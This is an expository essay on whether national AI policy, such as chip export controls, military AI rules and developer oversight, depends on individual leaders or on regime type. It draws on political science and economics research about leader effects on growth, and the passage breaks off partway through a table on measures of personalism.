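# How much national AI strategy depends on individual leaders rather than regime type

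## What would it mean for a country's AI policy to depend on its leader?

Governments spend public money on artificial intelligence (AI), decide which chips may leave the country, write rules for AI in weapons, supervise the companies that build it and negotiate about it with other governments. Presidents and party leaders sign many of these decisions, and journalists tend to attribute the resulting policies to them, rightly or wrongly. A policy that is one person's work may end when that person leaves office, but a new leader will change little if the policy follows from how the country chooses and controls its rulers, or from pressures any ruler would face. Anyone forecasting how a government will behave in five years, or deciding whether to trust a promise it made this year, has to judge which is the case.

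The question of how much leaders matter is much older than AI. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2008) describes two opposing views. In Thomas Carlyle's "Great Man" history, a few individuals cause the major events, while Tolstoy and Marx thought broad social and technological forces leave individuals little to decide. Twentieth-century social science leaned towards the second view. *Studying Leaders and Military Conflict* (Horowitz and Fuhrmann, 2018) reports that international relations scholars spent several decades studying the international system and domestic institutions and largely ignored leaders, until a newer wave of research returned to them. No study has yet directly measured the effect of leaders on AI policy, so claims about it rest on evidence from other fields, such as war and economic growth, and on judgement about how well that evidence applies to AI.

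### The parts of an AI posture

A state's AI posture is what it does about AI. It has five parts:

1. Support for development. China's government has made leadership in AI a national priority, as McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, notes.
2. Control of exports. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China.
3. Rules for military use. A directive that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 required weapon designs that let commanders exercise human judgement over the use of force.
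4. Oversight of developers at home. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies building the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.
5. Stance towards agreements abroad. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political commitment, meaning an understanding that is not legally binding and that a later leader can drop without breaking a treaty.

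Some of these parts may depend heavily on the leader while others hardly do, even in the same country and year. An American administration can grant an export licence without a vote in Congress. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of almost 580,000 chips in 2026 in return for a cut of the revenue. (Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives a larger total.) But a licence only permits a sale. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the Hopper chips it already had permission to sell, and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. The president has even less control over private investment in data centres. McBride credits American companies with driving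 the current generation of AI, and their boards decide how much to build.

### The leader who did not hold office

A leader effect is the difference between what a state does under one leader and what it would have done under another person who could plausibly have held office then. Only the first can be observed. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, the political scientist James Fearon (1991) explains this problem using degrees of freedom, which he counts as the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. One case and one proposed cause give −1 degrees of freedom, so no causal conclusion follows. The only remedy is to add cases. The analyst can imagine the same country with the cause removed, or look for real countries and periods that resemble it. Nobody can observe the imagined case, although it matches the real one in everything else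 relevant. If the analyst uses real cases instead, an unnoticed difference between them may lead the analyst to credit the leader with an effect that something else caused.

How much a leader seems to matter depends heavily on who the alternative is. Almost any president looks unique beside a citizen picked at random. In *How much does Trump matter?* (The Strategist, 2017), Joseph Nye describes a stricter test, in which he replaced each president with his most plausible contender and asked whether American primacy would still have come about. He concluded that economic size and geography would probably have produced it in some form, but that presidents strongly affected its timing and type. Gautam Mukunda, who studies leadership, uses a similar standard in the interview *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?*, where he counts as a leader's impact only what other people in the same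 situation would not have done.

By that standard, even a momentous act can have almost no leader effect. Thomas Jefferson's purchase of Louisiana from France greatly enlarged the United States, but according to an article in Fortune (2013), the likely alternatives, John Adams and James Madison, both supported the deal and could have carried it out. Such judgments are open to dispute, and a reviewer in Fortune (2012) doubted that Mukunda was right to treat Jefferson's part as minimal.

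The best-developed argument of this kind is about whether Al Gore, who narrowly lost the 2000 election to George W. Bush, would also have invaded Iraq in 2003. Harvey (2012), in *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War*, uses Gore's record and probable advisers to argue that momentum and path dependence, in which each decision narrows the options for the next, explain the war better than the ideology of Bush and his advisers. According to a summary from Dalhousie University (2009), Gore would also have faced similar pressure from the Washington establishment and the public. Stam, Ellis and Horowitz, in *Why Leaders Fight*, take the more common view that any president would probably have invaded Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001, but that the same was not true of Iraq.

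Saunders (2013) finds a gap in Harvey's case. Bush expected a limited war and disdained nation-building, while Gore thought nation-building necessary. Gore would therefore have been weighing a longer and costlier war, and might have stayed out for that reason. Her objection is strong because she accepts every pressure on Harvey's list and shows that they could still have led to a different decision. It also applies to AI. Two presidents under equal pressure to stay ahead of China could both "control chips" while one bans sales and the other licenses them for a fee.

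### When policy and leader change together

It is tempting to skip the imagined alternative and simply look at what happened when the leader changed. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent after his death, on the figures that Jones gives, and Deng Xiaoping's market reforms are an obvious explanation. Jones still warns that a single case could be coincidence. He also notes that causation can run the other way, since coups are less likely when growth is good and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. (Researchers who wanted a cleaner test turned to leaders who died in office, and found the largest effects on growth in autocracies.)

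Both warnings apply to AI, and the speed of the technology adds a third. Between one inauguration and the next, AI systems gain abilities that would force any government to revise its rules, so a new president's first AI policy differs from the old one partly because the technology has changed. Continuity doesn't show that the leader had no effect either, because a successor may keep a policy that the other plausible successor would have scrapped.

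Policy can also change sharply under the same leader. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) recounts that the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that it could again ship the H20, a processor designed to fit under American export limits. Comparing policy before and after a change of president would miss this reversal. The reversal is equally consistent with a president who was free to set policy and changed his mind, and with one whom a large company persuaded.

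### Regime type and the size of the leader effect

Regime type means the rules a country actually uses to choose and constrain its rulers, whatever its constitution says. Types include democracy, single-party rule, military rule and personal rule. A regime can outlast its leaders. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) treats China under the Communist Party as one regime with several leaders. When Islamic extremists killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. In Iran, the regime ended when the Shah fell in 1979. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies from 1946 to 2010 led to a change of regime.

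Autocracies differ in how much one person can do alone. Personalism is the degree to which power over appointments, security forces and policy lies with one person rather than with a party, an army or other institutions. An institutionalised autocracy is a non-democratic regime in which a party, an army or settled rules can constrain and replace the leader. In a junta, other officers command armed men, so they can credibly threaten to remove a dictator who ignores them. If the officer corps is disciplined, they can also credibly promise to support one who consults them. As Geddes and colleagues explain, a factionalised army can't make that promise, because junior officers may launch a coup anyway, and the dictator then has less reason to consult anyone. Civilian rules can also constrain a leader. Anne Meng's research on 46 African countries, outlined in Stanford FSI's *Constraining Dictatorship*,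 follows the spread of term limits, succession procedures and power-sharing in cabinets.

Every leader has a support coalition, the groups whose backing keeps the leader in office. This coalition can change while the regime stays the same, as often happens when a democracy elects the opposition. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) presents a dataset that identifies which changes of leader also brought a change in support coalition.

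A country's regime type does much to determine how large an effect its leader can have, though people often treat the two as rival explanations, as if more of one meant less of the other. Regime type affects the leader's influence in three ways.

A political system can reduce how much the choice of leader matters by screening candidates over a long period. Mukunda uses the example of General Electric, which constantly evaluated candidates for chief executive for some twenty years. By the end, the finalists were so alike that it hardly mattered who won. A party that promotes officials step by step over decades may also produce leaders who are much alike. Looser selection lets in people whom nobody has watched for long. Abraham Lincoln had served two years in Congress before he became president, and Woodrow Wilson had governed New Jersey for a year and a half.

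A country's political system can let courts, legislatures and coalition partners block what a leader wants, or it can leave the leader free, as highly personalist regimes do. Jones, following Max Weber, treats the authority of institutions and the authority of individuals as substitutes.

A leader's effect on AI policy is roughly *c* × *d*, which combines constraint and selection. Here *d* is the distance between what the actual leader wants and what the plausible alternative would have wanted, and *c*, between 0 and 1, is the share of that distance that remains after the constraints on the office. Nobody has measured either quantity for AI, so the formula is only an aid to thinking, but it helps avoid the common mistake of confusing a leader's power with the leader's effect. A leader with enormous power (*c* near 1) has a small effect if the party would otherwise have installed someone who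 wanted the same things. The value of *c* also varies between parts of a country's AI posture. For an American president, it is high for export licences and low for anything that needs a new statute.

*c* does not stay fixed either, since leaders can rewrite the rules they inherit. Paul Biya took over Cameroon in an orderly succession, then narrowed a coalition of many regions and ethnic groups to his own southern one. Geddes and colleagues count the result as a new regime.

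### Explanations that leave the leader out

Some explanations give little weight to either the leader or the regime. Byman and Pollack think individuals matter, but they summarise the sceptics' belief that the international system, domestic politics and institutions far outweigh the influence of individuals.

Competition between great powers is the main pressure that could push different leaders toward the same AI policy. Suppose AI adds to military and economic strength, and neither of two rivals can be sure what the other is building. A state that holds back while its rival presses on falls behind. If both press on, neither gains much, but both avoid falling behind. Leaders then have the same reason to compete whether or not they like the race. The broad record fits this account. McBride describes the United States using export controls to protect its lead, and China rapidly building up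 its own chip industry.

Competition explains the direction of policy better than its content. A president who cared only about winning could either allow or block chip sales to China, because sales might keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware or might arm a rival. Goddard and Newman (2025) raise the broader difficulty that the Trump administration has seemed willing to make deals with China and Russia while pressuring allies such as Canada and Denmark, which great-power competition does not obviously predict. Gunitsky and Sinanoglu (2026) go further, arguing in *The Personalist Global Order* that the whims of three nuclear-armed leaders now drive great-power policy.

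Firms, ministries and armed forces could also drive a country's AI policy. Companies employ most of the engineers and hold most of the capital. Officials draft the options that reach the leader and carry out the decision afterwards, and military procurement programmes can outlast a presidency. Dictators face these constraints too. Geddes and colleagues observe that in some party-based dictatorships, local officials distort decisions from the top for their own benefit or never carry them out.

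In November 2026, the US administration tightened its limits on AI chip exports in the week of Trump's planned visit to China, while its members disagreed about chip sales abroad (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). This disagreement is weaker evidence against a leader effect than it seems, because the president appoints the people who disagree, and another president would have appointed others.

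### What each explanation predicts

The explanations' predictions differ most clearly for a succession, when one leader replaces another under the rules (an election, a term limit, a party decision), outside the rules (a coup, a killing, a revolt) or after a death in office. In their pure forms, the explanations predict the following.

| If AI posture depends mainly on | After a succession it should | Between successions it should change when |
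|---|---|---|
| The leader | Move towards what the newcomer already wanted, most of all in the parts the office controls directly | The leader has a change of mind |
| The support coalition | Move only if the newcomer relies on different groups | The backers' interests shift |
| Regime type | Stay much the same unless the rules for choosing and constraining rulers change too | Those rules change |
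| Great-power competition | Keep its direction under any successor | A rival catches up or falls behind |
| Firms, ministries and armed forces | Stay close to existing contracts, programmes and rules, even if the speeches change | Profits, budgets or investment shift |

Policy continuity after a succession is weak evidence about whether leaders matter, because we would expect it under several rows of the table, including a strong leader effect if the outgoing leader picked a like-minded successor. A break in policy is stronger evidence that they do, especially if the new leader argued for it before taking office, relies on much the same backers and faces an unchanged rival. Even then, the new leader has to be compared with the runner-up. If the runner-up had promised the same break, the change of leader did not cause it.

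## How can a leader's effect be told apart from luck, and how large is it?

Comparing a leader with the runner-up depends on a judgement about what the runner-up would have done. Economists have looked for firmer evidence by pooling data on hundreds of leaders and checking whether countries fare differently under different leaders. Most of this work is about economic growth, because many countries have yearly growth figures going back decades. Selection and luck complicate this work, and would complicate any study of AI policy.

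### Selection and luck

Selection is a problem because recessions push leaders out, as Jones noted. The successor then takes over near the bottom of the slump, when growth would probably recover under anyone. The same problem arises with policy. Voters frightened of China may elect a president who promises strict chip controls, but a rival facing the same voters might have imposed them too.

Most leaders don't serve for long, and a short record can look remarkable by chance. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) illustrates this with American football. After allowing for the strength of opponents, Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season of any coach in the National Football League. Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which coaches made no difference, and in 62 per cent of them at least one coach had a first season as good as Walsh's. They needed five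 seasons before they could show that any coach was better than average. An American president gets four years before re-election, and has far less control over the economy than a coach has over a team.

### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, dealt with selection by studying leaders who died of illness or in accidents. A heart attack, unlike an election defeat or a coup, comes at a more or less random time. (They checked this, and found that growth in earlier years did not predict the deaths.)

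Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since an assassin may be reacting to conditions in the country. That left 77 deaths, 65 natural and 12 accidental. Growth data existed for 62. Five of these came so soon after another leader's death in the same country that the two periods overlapped, so the final sample had 57 deaths. It includes the deaths of Mao Zedong, President Samora Machel of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash, and Harold Holt, the Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving.

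For each death, Jones and Olken took average growth over the five years afterwards and subtracted average growth over the five years before, leaving out the year of the death. Growth always changes a little between one five-year period and the next, so they asked whether it changed more than usual for that country. If growth varies from year to year with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of *T* years has a variance of 2σ²/*T* from chance alone. Their statistic *J* is the average, over all the deaths, of

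(growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/*T*).

*J* should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 6 per cent of the time. A second test, which assumed nothing about how growth behaves, ranked the change at each death against the changes in the same country's other years. If leaders made no difference, a result at least as extreme as the one found would occur 1.7 per cent of the time (p = 0.017). The effect vanished, as it should, when the deaths were treated as if they had happened five or six years earlier.

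The size of the effect follows from how far *J* exceeds 1. Suppose that the quality of leaders, measured in points of annual growth, has standard deviation θ, and that the quality of successive leaders has correlation ρ. Then

*J* = 1 + *T*θ²(1 − ρ)/σ².

With *J* = 1.312, *T* = 5, σ = 6 percentage points and ρ = 0, θ² is 0.312 × 36/5, or about 2.25, so θ is about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation above average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which over ten years makes a country about 16 per cent richer than it would have been under an average leader. The true spread could be larger, because a dead leader's successor is often a deputy or relative with similar views. That makes ρ positive and hides part of the difference between leaders.

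The effect came from autocracies. *J* was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats in the sample, which implies 2.1 points of growth per standard deviation, and 1.00 for the 22 leaders of democracies. Among the autocrats, the effects were clearest for those who ruled without political parties, which was an early hint that personal power matters.

This split between regimes is less secure than the overall finding. *Is newer better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2013) showed that growth estimates in the Penn World Table, which Jones and Olken used, differ substantially between versions. A 2009 draft of the paper reran Jones and Olken's analysis on the next version and found that autocrats' deaths no longer had a significant effect, while democratic leaders' deaths did. Jones and Olken replied that their results held if they used the ranking test or filled in the countries missing from the new version.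 With only 29 deaths in one group and 22 in the other, a few revised figures can change the result.

A leader's sudden death may also disrupt a government whoever takes over, and the test might be detecting that disruption rather than the leader's effect. In simulations described in Berry and Fowler's *Supplementary Materials for Leadership or luck?* (2021), even modest disruption from changing leaders caused a test of this kind to show leader effects that did not exist. But their simulated test compared single years, while Jones and Olken compared five-year averages that left out the year of the death. Jones and Olken's results for autocrats were similar when they left out one or two more years. Growth also rose slightly after autocrats died, though disruption should have lowered it.

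Hereditary monarchy offers another way to avoid the selection problem, because kings took the throne by birth, regardless of how the state was doing. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters: The Effect of European Monarchs on State Performance*, compared rulers' cognitive ability with how well their states did. Historians may have rated a king as able because his reign went well, so they also used rulers' degree of inbreeding, which varied almost at random and couldn't be affected by later success. According to *Do Leaders Matter?* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the study covered 331 monarchs in 13 states between 990 and 1800, and a ruler's talent mattered more where no parliament constrained him. Medieval kingdoms were very different from modern states, but this evidence doesn't depend on modern growth statistics or on a few dozen leaders'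 deaths.

### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, so Jones and Olken had to leave out most of the leaders in their data. Berry and Fowler's method, randomisation inference, uses all of them. It relies on *r*², the share of the variation in growth that goes away once each leader is given his or her own average. The steps are:

1. Calculate *r*² with the leaders in their real order.
2. Shuffle the order of leaders within each country, keeping every leader's term as one unbroken block of its true length.
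3. Calculate *r*² again, as if the shuffled leaders had really served in those years.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and record how often the shuffled *r*² is higher than the real one. That proportion is the p-value.

Take an invented country with three leaders. A serves two years, with growth of 1 and 3 per cent. B serves three years, with growth of 7, 6 and 8 per cent. C serves five years, with growth of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 3 per cent. The growth figures stay where they are, and only the boundaries between leaders move. Three leaders can serve in six orders:

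| Order of leaders | Years in each term | *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (real) | 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 | 0.87 |
| B, A, C | 1–3, 4–5, 6–10 | 0.51 |
| A, C, B | 1–2, 3–7, 8–10 | 0.36 |
| C, A, B | 1–5, 6–7, 8–10 | 0.24 |
| C, B, A | 1–5, 6–8, 9–10 | 0.22 |
| B, C, A | 1–3, 4–8, 9–10 | 0.09 |

The real order fits best, because growth jumped when B arrived and dropped when B left. But one of the six possible orders must fit best, so the real one would do so about one time in six even if leaders made no difference. If a second country showed an equally clear pattern, the chance of both results arising by luck would be about 1 in 36. Pooling many countries in this way gives the test its power.

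The example works only because the terms differ in length. If all three leaders had served the same number of years, every order would put the boundaries in the same places, and the shuffled *r*² would always equal the real one.

Shuffling also keeps a trend from being mistaken for the effect of leaders. Suppose that growth in the same country had risen by one point every year, from 1 to 10 per cent, whoever was in charge. The leaders would appear to explain 85 per cent of the variation. But *r*² would be 0.85 in all six orders, so the test would find no evidence that the leaders mattered. Berry and Fowler found a real case among American mayors, who appeared to explain 60.8 per cent of the variation in local employment. When the mayors were randomly shuffled, the figure was 60.6 per cent.

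They applied the test to national leaders from 1876 to 2010. Across all countries, *r*² was 0.275 in the real order and averaged 0.244 after shuffling, and only 3 of 1,000 shuffles gave a higher value than the real order. There was some evidence of leader effects in the 29 countries that were autocracies throughout (p = 0.053) and strong evidence in the 89 that switched between regimes (p = 0.006). In the 35 that were always democracies, the real order fit the data no better than the shuffled ones (p = 0.506). Jones and Olken found much the same split from 57 leaders' deaths. This test used different growth data and many more leaders, so it makes the split more believable.

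The null result for democracies could come from tight constraints (a small *c* in the formula *c* × *d*) or from leaders who are much alike (a small *d*), and Berry and Fowler's test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Berry and Fowler estimate the effect at about 1.5 percentage points of growth per standard deviation of leader quality, nearly identical to the earlier estimate. They also write that leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries, but this figure seems to be closer to a ratio of standard deviations than a share of variance. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 6 points and leader effects have a standard deviation of 1.5, leaders account for (1.5/6)² of the variance, or about 6 per cent. Under either reading, most of the yearly variation in a country's growth is not explained by who is in office.

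Unlike the study of deaths, this method assumes that results don't affect how long leaders stay in office. If voters keep lucky leaders and dismiss unlucky ones, luck and tenure will be correlated even if leaders have no effect. Berry and Fowler work through a simple case in which every leader with a bad first term is removed and nobody can serve more than two terms. The test then finds leader effects too often if good outcomes are more common than bad ones, and too rarely if they are less common. In practice the bias looks small. Growth one standard deviation higher in a given year reduced a leader's chance of losing office the next year by only 2.4 percentage points, against an average of 19 per cent. In simulations with that much feedback and no leader effects, the test wrongly found an effect 5.5 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent.

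### Working out which leaders mattered

Both methods can test whether leaders differ from one another at all, but they can't show whether a particular leader, such as Deng Xiaoping, was good for growth. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to estimate the effect on growth of every national leader since 1950, using a technique developed to measure how much individual schoolteachers raise test scores.

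They treat a country's growth, after removing whatever was happening across its region that year, as the sum of three parts: the leader's contribution, a lasting country effect and random noise. To estimate the leader's contribution, they take average growth in office, subtract part of the average under the country's other leaders, and shrink the result towards zero. Leaving aside the country effect, the fraction that survives the shrinking is

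ψ = σ_L² ÷ (σ_L² + σ_N²/*T*),

where σ_L is the spread of leader quality, σ_N is the yearly noise and *T* is the number of years in office. A leader gets little credit for a good record if the term was short or the country's growth is erratic.

To apply their estimates of the spread and the noise, suppose that an autocrat and a democrat each serve five years and both countries grow 4 percentage points a year faster than expected.

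| | Autocracy or transition country | Established democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of leader quality (σ_L) | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |
| Yearly noise (σ_N) | 4.99 points | 2.62 points |
| Share of the record credited to the leader (ψ) | 27% | 44% |
| Estimated contribution to growth | +1.1 points | +1.8 points |
| 95% interval | −1.2 to +3.3 | +0.2 to +3.3 |

The records are identical, but only the democrat's contribution can be distinguished from zero. Autocrats seem to vary more in quality (though the difference is not statistically significant), but growth in their countries is also almost twice as noisy. These differences roughly cancel out, which is why Easterly and Pennings found that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a contribution distinguishable from zero.

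Of 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete data, only 44 had a contribution to economic growth that differed significantly from zero. Sixteen of the 44 (36 per cent) led established democracies, compared with 27 per cent of the whole group. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, at 3.25 percentage points a year. Deng Xiaoping ranked 186th, and his contribution was not significant because Chinese growth is noisy and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Chad's economy shrank by an average of 16 per cent a year for three years under Goukouni Oueddei, but his contribution wasn't significant either, because growth in Chad is so erratic that even this could have been bad luck.

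Average growth in office is a very poor guide to what a leader contributed. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true effect, judging leaders by average growth gave a typical error of 3.2 points, while assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.5. The best possible method reduced the error only to 1.3. A leader whose average growth was one point higher contributed only about 0.18 points more.

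These results mostly don't contradict the other two studies, because researchers can estimate that leaders vary by 1.5 points without being able to tell which leaders were good and which were lucky. Easterly and Pennings put the overall spread at 1.33 points, close to the estimate from deaths in office.

The three studies do disagree about democracies. Easterly and Pennings estimate a spread of 1.04 points among democratic leaders, well above zero, while the other two studies find no detectable effect. The difference may come from their method, which treats the noise in each year as independent of the last, even though booms and slumps run for several years and can coincide with one leader's term. In their 2017 draft, *Shrinking dictators*, they acknowledged that such lasting influences would be counted as leader effects and inflate the estimates. Berry and Fowler's shuffling removes much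 of that inflation. Easterly and Pennings also found in the draft that, in one version of the growth data, leader effects varied as much in democracies as in autocracies. The evidence still leans towards larger effects on growth in autocracies, but too weakly to support strong conclusions.

If autocrats do have larger effects, one study suggests that those effects are more often bad than good. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and counted the autocrats whose countries grew significantly faster or slower than average. Chance alone should put 2.5 per cent of autocrats in each group. They found 6.8 per cent in the slow group, significantly more than chance would produce, but only 3.3 per cent in the fast group, which is not a significant difference. Growth under the autocrats in the fast group was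 also no faster than just before they took power, so they seem to have inherited it.

The finding about good autocrats is more convincing than the one about bad ones. Rizio and Skali's baseline compares each autocrat with the average for all countries, and autocracies tend to grow more slowly, so a mediocre autocrat in a slow-growing country can be classed as bad. They also found that growth fell when the bad autocrats arrived, but they had picked those autocrats for their low growth, so some fall was likely. Picking the good autocrats for their high growth should likewise have made them look better than they were, yet Rizio and Skali found no improvement in growth when they arrived.

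### From growth to AI policy

Economic growth depends on harvests, world prices and the decisions of millions of people, whereas a government largely chooses its AI posture. We would therefore expect leaders to affect AI posture more than they affect growth, including in democracies. The evidence for this is mixed.

Berry and Fowler found that American states' revenue, federal aid and property crime varied with the governor, but income and employment did not. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans barely changed these results, so individual governors mattered even within the same party. A democratic leader can evidently affect policy without visibly affecting the economy.

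Other results suggest that outcomes that look like a leader's choice can be largely outside the leader's control. Jones and Olken applied their test to policy as well as growth, and found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but found no clear change in the growth of government spending, the growth of trade or the level of armed conflict. Their data were limited, however. They had tariff rates for only 16 of the deaths, and wars are rare enough that the test could easily have missed an effect. Berry and Fowler found that American mayors had no detectable effect on the number or pay of city employees, or on crime, although mayors appoint the police chief.

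By analogy, AI chip export licences should behave like state revenue under a governor, and private investment in data centres like state employment. This is a judgement, and testing it would require a yearly score for each part of a country's AI posture, on the same scale for many countries and over several changes of leader. No such series exists. The 1.5 points of growth can't substitute for one, because they can't be converted into stricter export controls or looser rules for autonomous weapons.

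Even a perfect series for the two leading AI powers would not be enough on its own to separate a leader's effect from luck. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, practically the whole time that governments have had AI strategies, so China offers no other leader to compare him with. In the United States, Donald Trump's first term and Joe Biden's term each lasted four years, so swapping them leaves the boundary between them in the same place and Berry and Fowler's test would give no information. AI spending, the number of AI rules and much else that a series would record have also tended to rise over time, as in the invented country where three leaders who did nothing seemed to explain 85 per cent of growth. Claims about what Trump or Xi has done to AI policy therefore have to rest on other evidence: what they wanted before they had the power to act, which decisions they took against their own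 officials' advice, and what their rivals were promising at the time.

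## Do leaders matter more where power is personal?

The growth studies suggest that leaders matter more in autocracies, but autocracies differ widely in how many people have a say. A circle of senior officials ran the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev, while Muammar Gaddafi set policy in Libya on his own whims. If leaders matter because nobody can stop them, Gaddafi should have mattered far more than Brezhnev. Jones and Olken's finding about autocrats without parties fits this, but it rests on very few leaders' deaths. Testing the idea more widely requires a measure of how personal a leader's power is.

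### From yes-or-no answers to a score

Geddes, Wright and Frantz built such a measure for dictatorships. For each year of a dictator's rule, they recorded whether the leader

1. gave high office to people for their personal loyalty;
2. founded the party that supported the regime;
3. chose the members of the party's executive committee;
4. faced no party committee that did more than approve his decisions;
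5. personally controlled the security services;
6. promoted officers for loyalty, or for belonging to his own group;
7. set up armed units outside the army's normal chain of command;
8. imprisoned or killed officers without a fair trial.

A plain count of the "yes" answers would treat them all as equally telling. Geddes and colleagues instead used item response theory, a method that examiners use to score pupils on questions of unequal difficulty. Nobody can observe a pupil's ability directly, but able pupils get more answers right. More personalist leaders likewise collect more "yes" answers. The chance of a "yes" to one question is

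1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(*θ* − *δ*))),

where *θ* is the leader's personalism, *δ* is the level of personalism at which "yes" becomes as likely as "no", and *β* is how steeply the chance rises around that level. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the answers together.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, took a similar approach to elected leaders from 1991 to 2020, and their published values of *δ* and *β* show how much the questions differ. Suppose that one leader has average personalism (*θ* = 0) and another is one unit above average:

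| | *δ* | *β* | Chance of "yes" at *θ* = 0 | Chance of "yes" at *θ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded the party that backed him or her | 0.69 | 2.46 | 15% | 68% |
| Earlier held office as an independent | 3.92 | 0.54 | 11% | 17% |

Founding a party is strong evidence of personalism, unlike having sat as an independent, which is hardly evidence at all. (Frantz and colleagues print the formula as *δ* + *βθ* instead of the usual *β*(*θ* − *δ*). They seem to have used the usual form, because with their numbers the printed one would give the average leader a two-in-three chance of having founded a party.) Among Venezuela's presidents, Hugo Chávez, who founded his own party, scores 2.55, while Carlos Andrés Pérez, who rose through an old one, scores −1.34.

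The questions for democracies are different because elected leaders rarely have private armies and bargain mainly with their parties. Eight of the ten questions concern the leader's history before taking office, such as years in the party and posts held. Frantz and colleagues chose them to avoid circular reasoning, since a measure of personalism that counted attacks on judges could not then be used to explain those attacks. As a result, the score largely leaves out what a leader does in office. Only two answers can change while a leader is in power: experts' ratings of how far the party is one person's vehicle, and of how far the government presents the leader as extraordinary.

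For dictatorships, most of the answers can change from one year to the next, so a regime can move along the scale while its constitution and ruling party stay the same. A dictator who gains control of army promotions in his tenth year scores higher from then on. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* treats personalism, party dominance and military rule as separate dimensions, and finds that all three vary over time. A country can therefore have a powerful ruling party and still move towards personal rule. It can also do so without becoming more autocratic overall, because these dimensions are unrelated to the usual scales from democracy to autocracy.

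### Who can punish a dictator?

Leaders should behave differently where the score is high, and the best-known evidence that they do concerns war. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks (2012) argues that a ruler who begins a foolish war risks losing office if insiders can remove him and think he deserves it. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership, who had their own standing in the party, voted him out in 1964. Ministers can't easily do the same when they owe their posts to the ruler and his security services tap their telephones.

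What the insiders want matters too. Weeks expects civilian officials to be sceptical of force, and military officers less so. Combining the two questions gives four kinds of dictatorship:

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Insiders cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine | Boss |
| Military | Junta | Strongman |

She found that machines started conflicts no more often than democracies did, while the other three kinds were more belligerent. People other than voters can therefore be an effective check on a leader, but such a check doesn't guarantee peace, because officers in a junta can hold their leader to account and still favour war.

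The result for juntas may reflect dangerous neighbours, which could make both military takeovers and wars more likely. On personal rule, Weeks argues that personalist regimes both fail to restrain belligerent leaders and tend to select them, because the traits that help someone seize personal power also incline that person to use force. In the formula *c* × *d*, missing restraints raise *c*. But if all plausible rulers have risen in the same way, they may want much the same things, which would make *d* small. Personal rule can therefore make a country more warlike without making it matter very much which ruler is in charge.

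Her argument applies most naturally to military AI. Where officers or party elders can punish a leader for a disaster, they have reason to ask whether an autonomous weapon works before he orders its use. A personalist ruler can order its use without facing that question. This is an inference from decisions about war, and nobody has tested it on rules for AI weapons. The argument probably applies less well to industrial policy, where a mistake takes years to become visible and insiders may never agree on who was at fault.

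### The growth penalty

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025, revised January 2026) examines whether personal rule also harms the economy, using data on up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. In the raw figures, democracies grew by 2.4 per cent a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31 per cent and personalist autocracies by 1.37 per cent. Growing one percentage point faster each year for fifty years makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

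Personalist countries may have been poorer or worse placed to begin with, so Blattman and colleagues estimated

log income = *a* × autocracy + *p* × personalist autocracy + income in each of the last four years + country effect + year effect.

"Autocracy" equals 1 for every autocracy, and "personalist autocracy" equals 1 only for the personalist ones. *a* therefore compares institutionalised autocracies with democracies, and *p* is the further gain or loss from personal rule. The country effect removes lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect removes worldwide booms and slumps. Past income is included to address the selection problem, because regimes, like leaders, often fall during recessions.

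In this model, institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies on every measure. The estimate of *p* depended heavily on how the researchers measured personalism:

| Measure of personalism | What it is about | Income in the first year, against an institutionalised autocracy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner's index | Posts the ruler holds, freedom from party and army | −0.99% | Yes |
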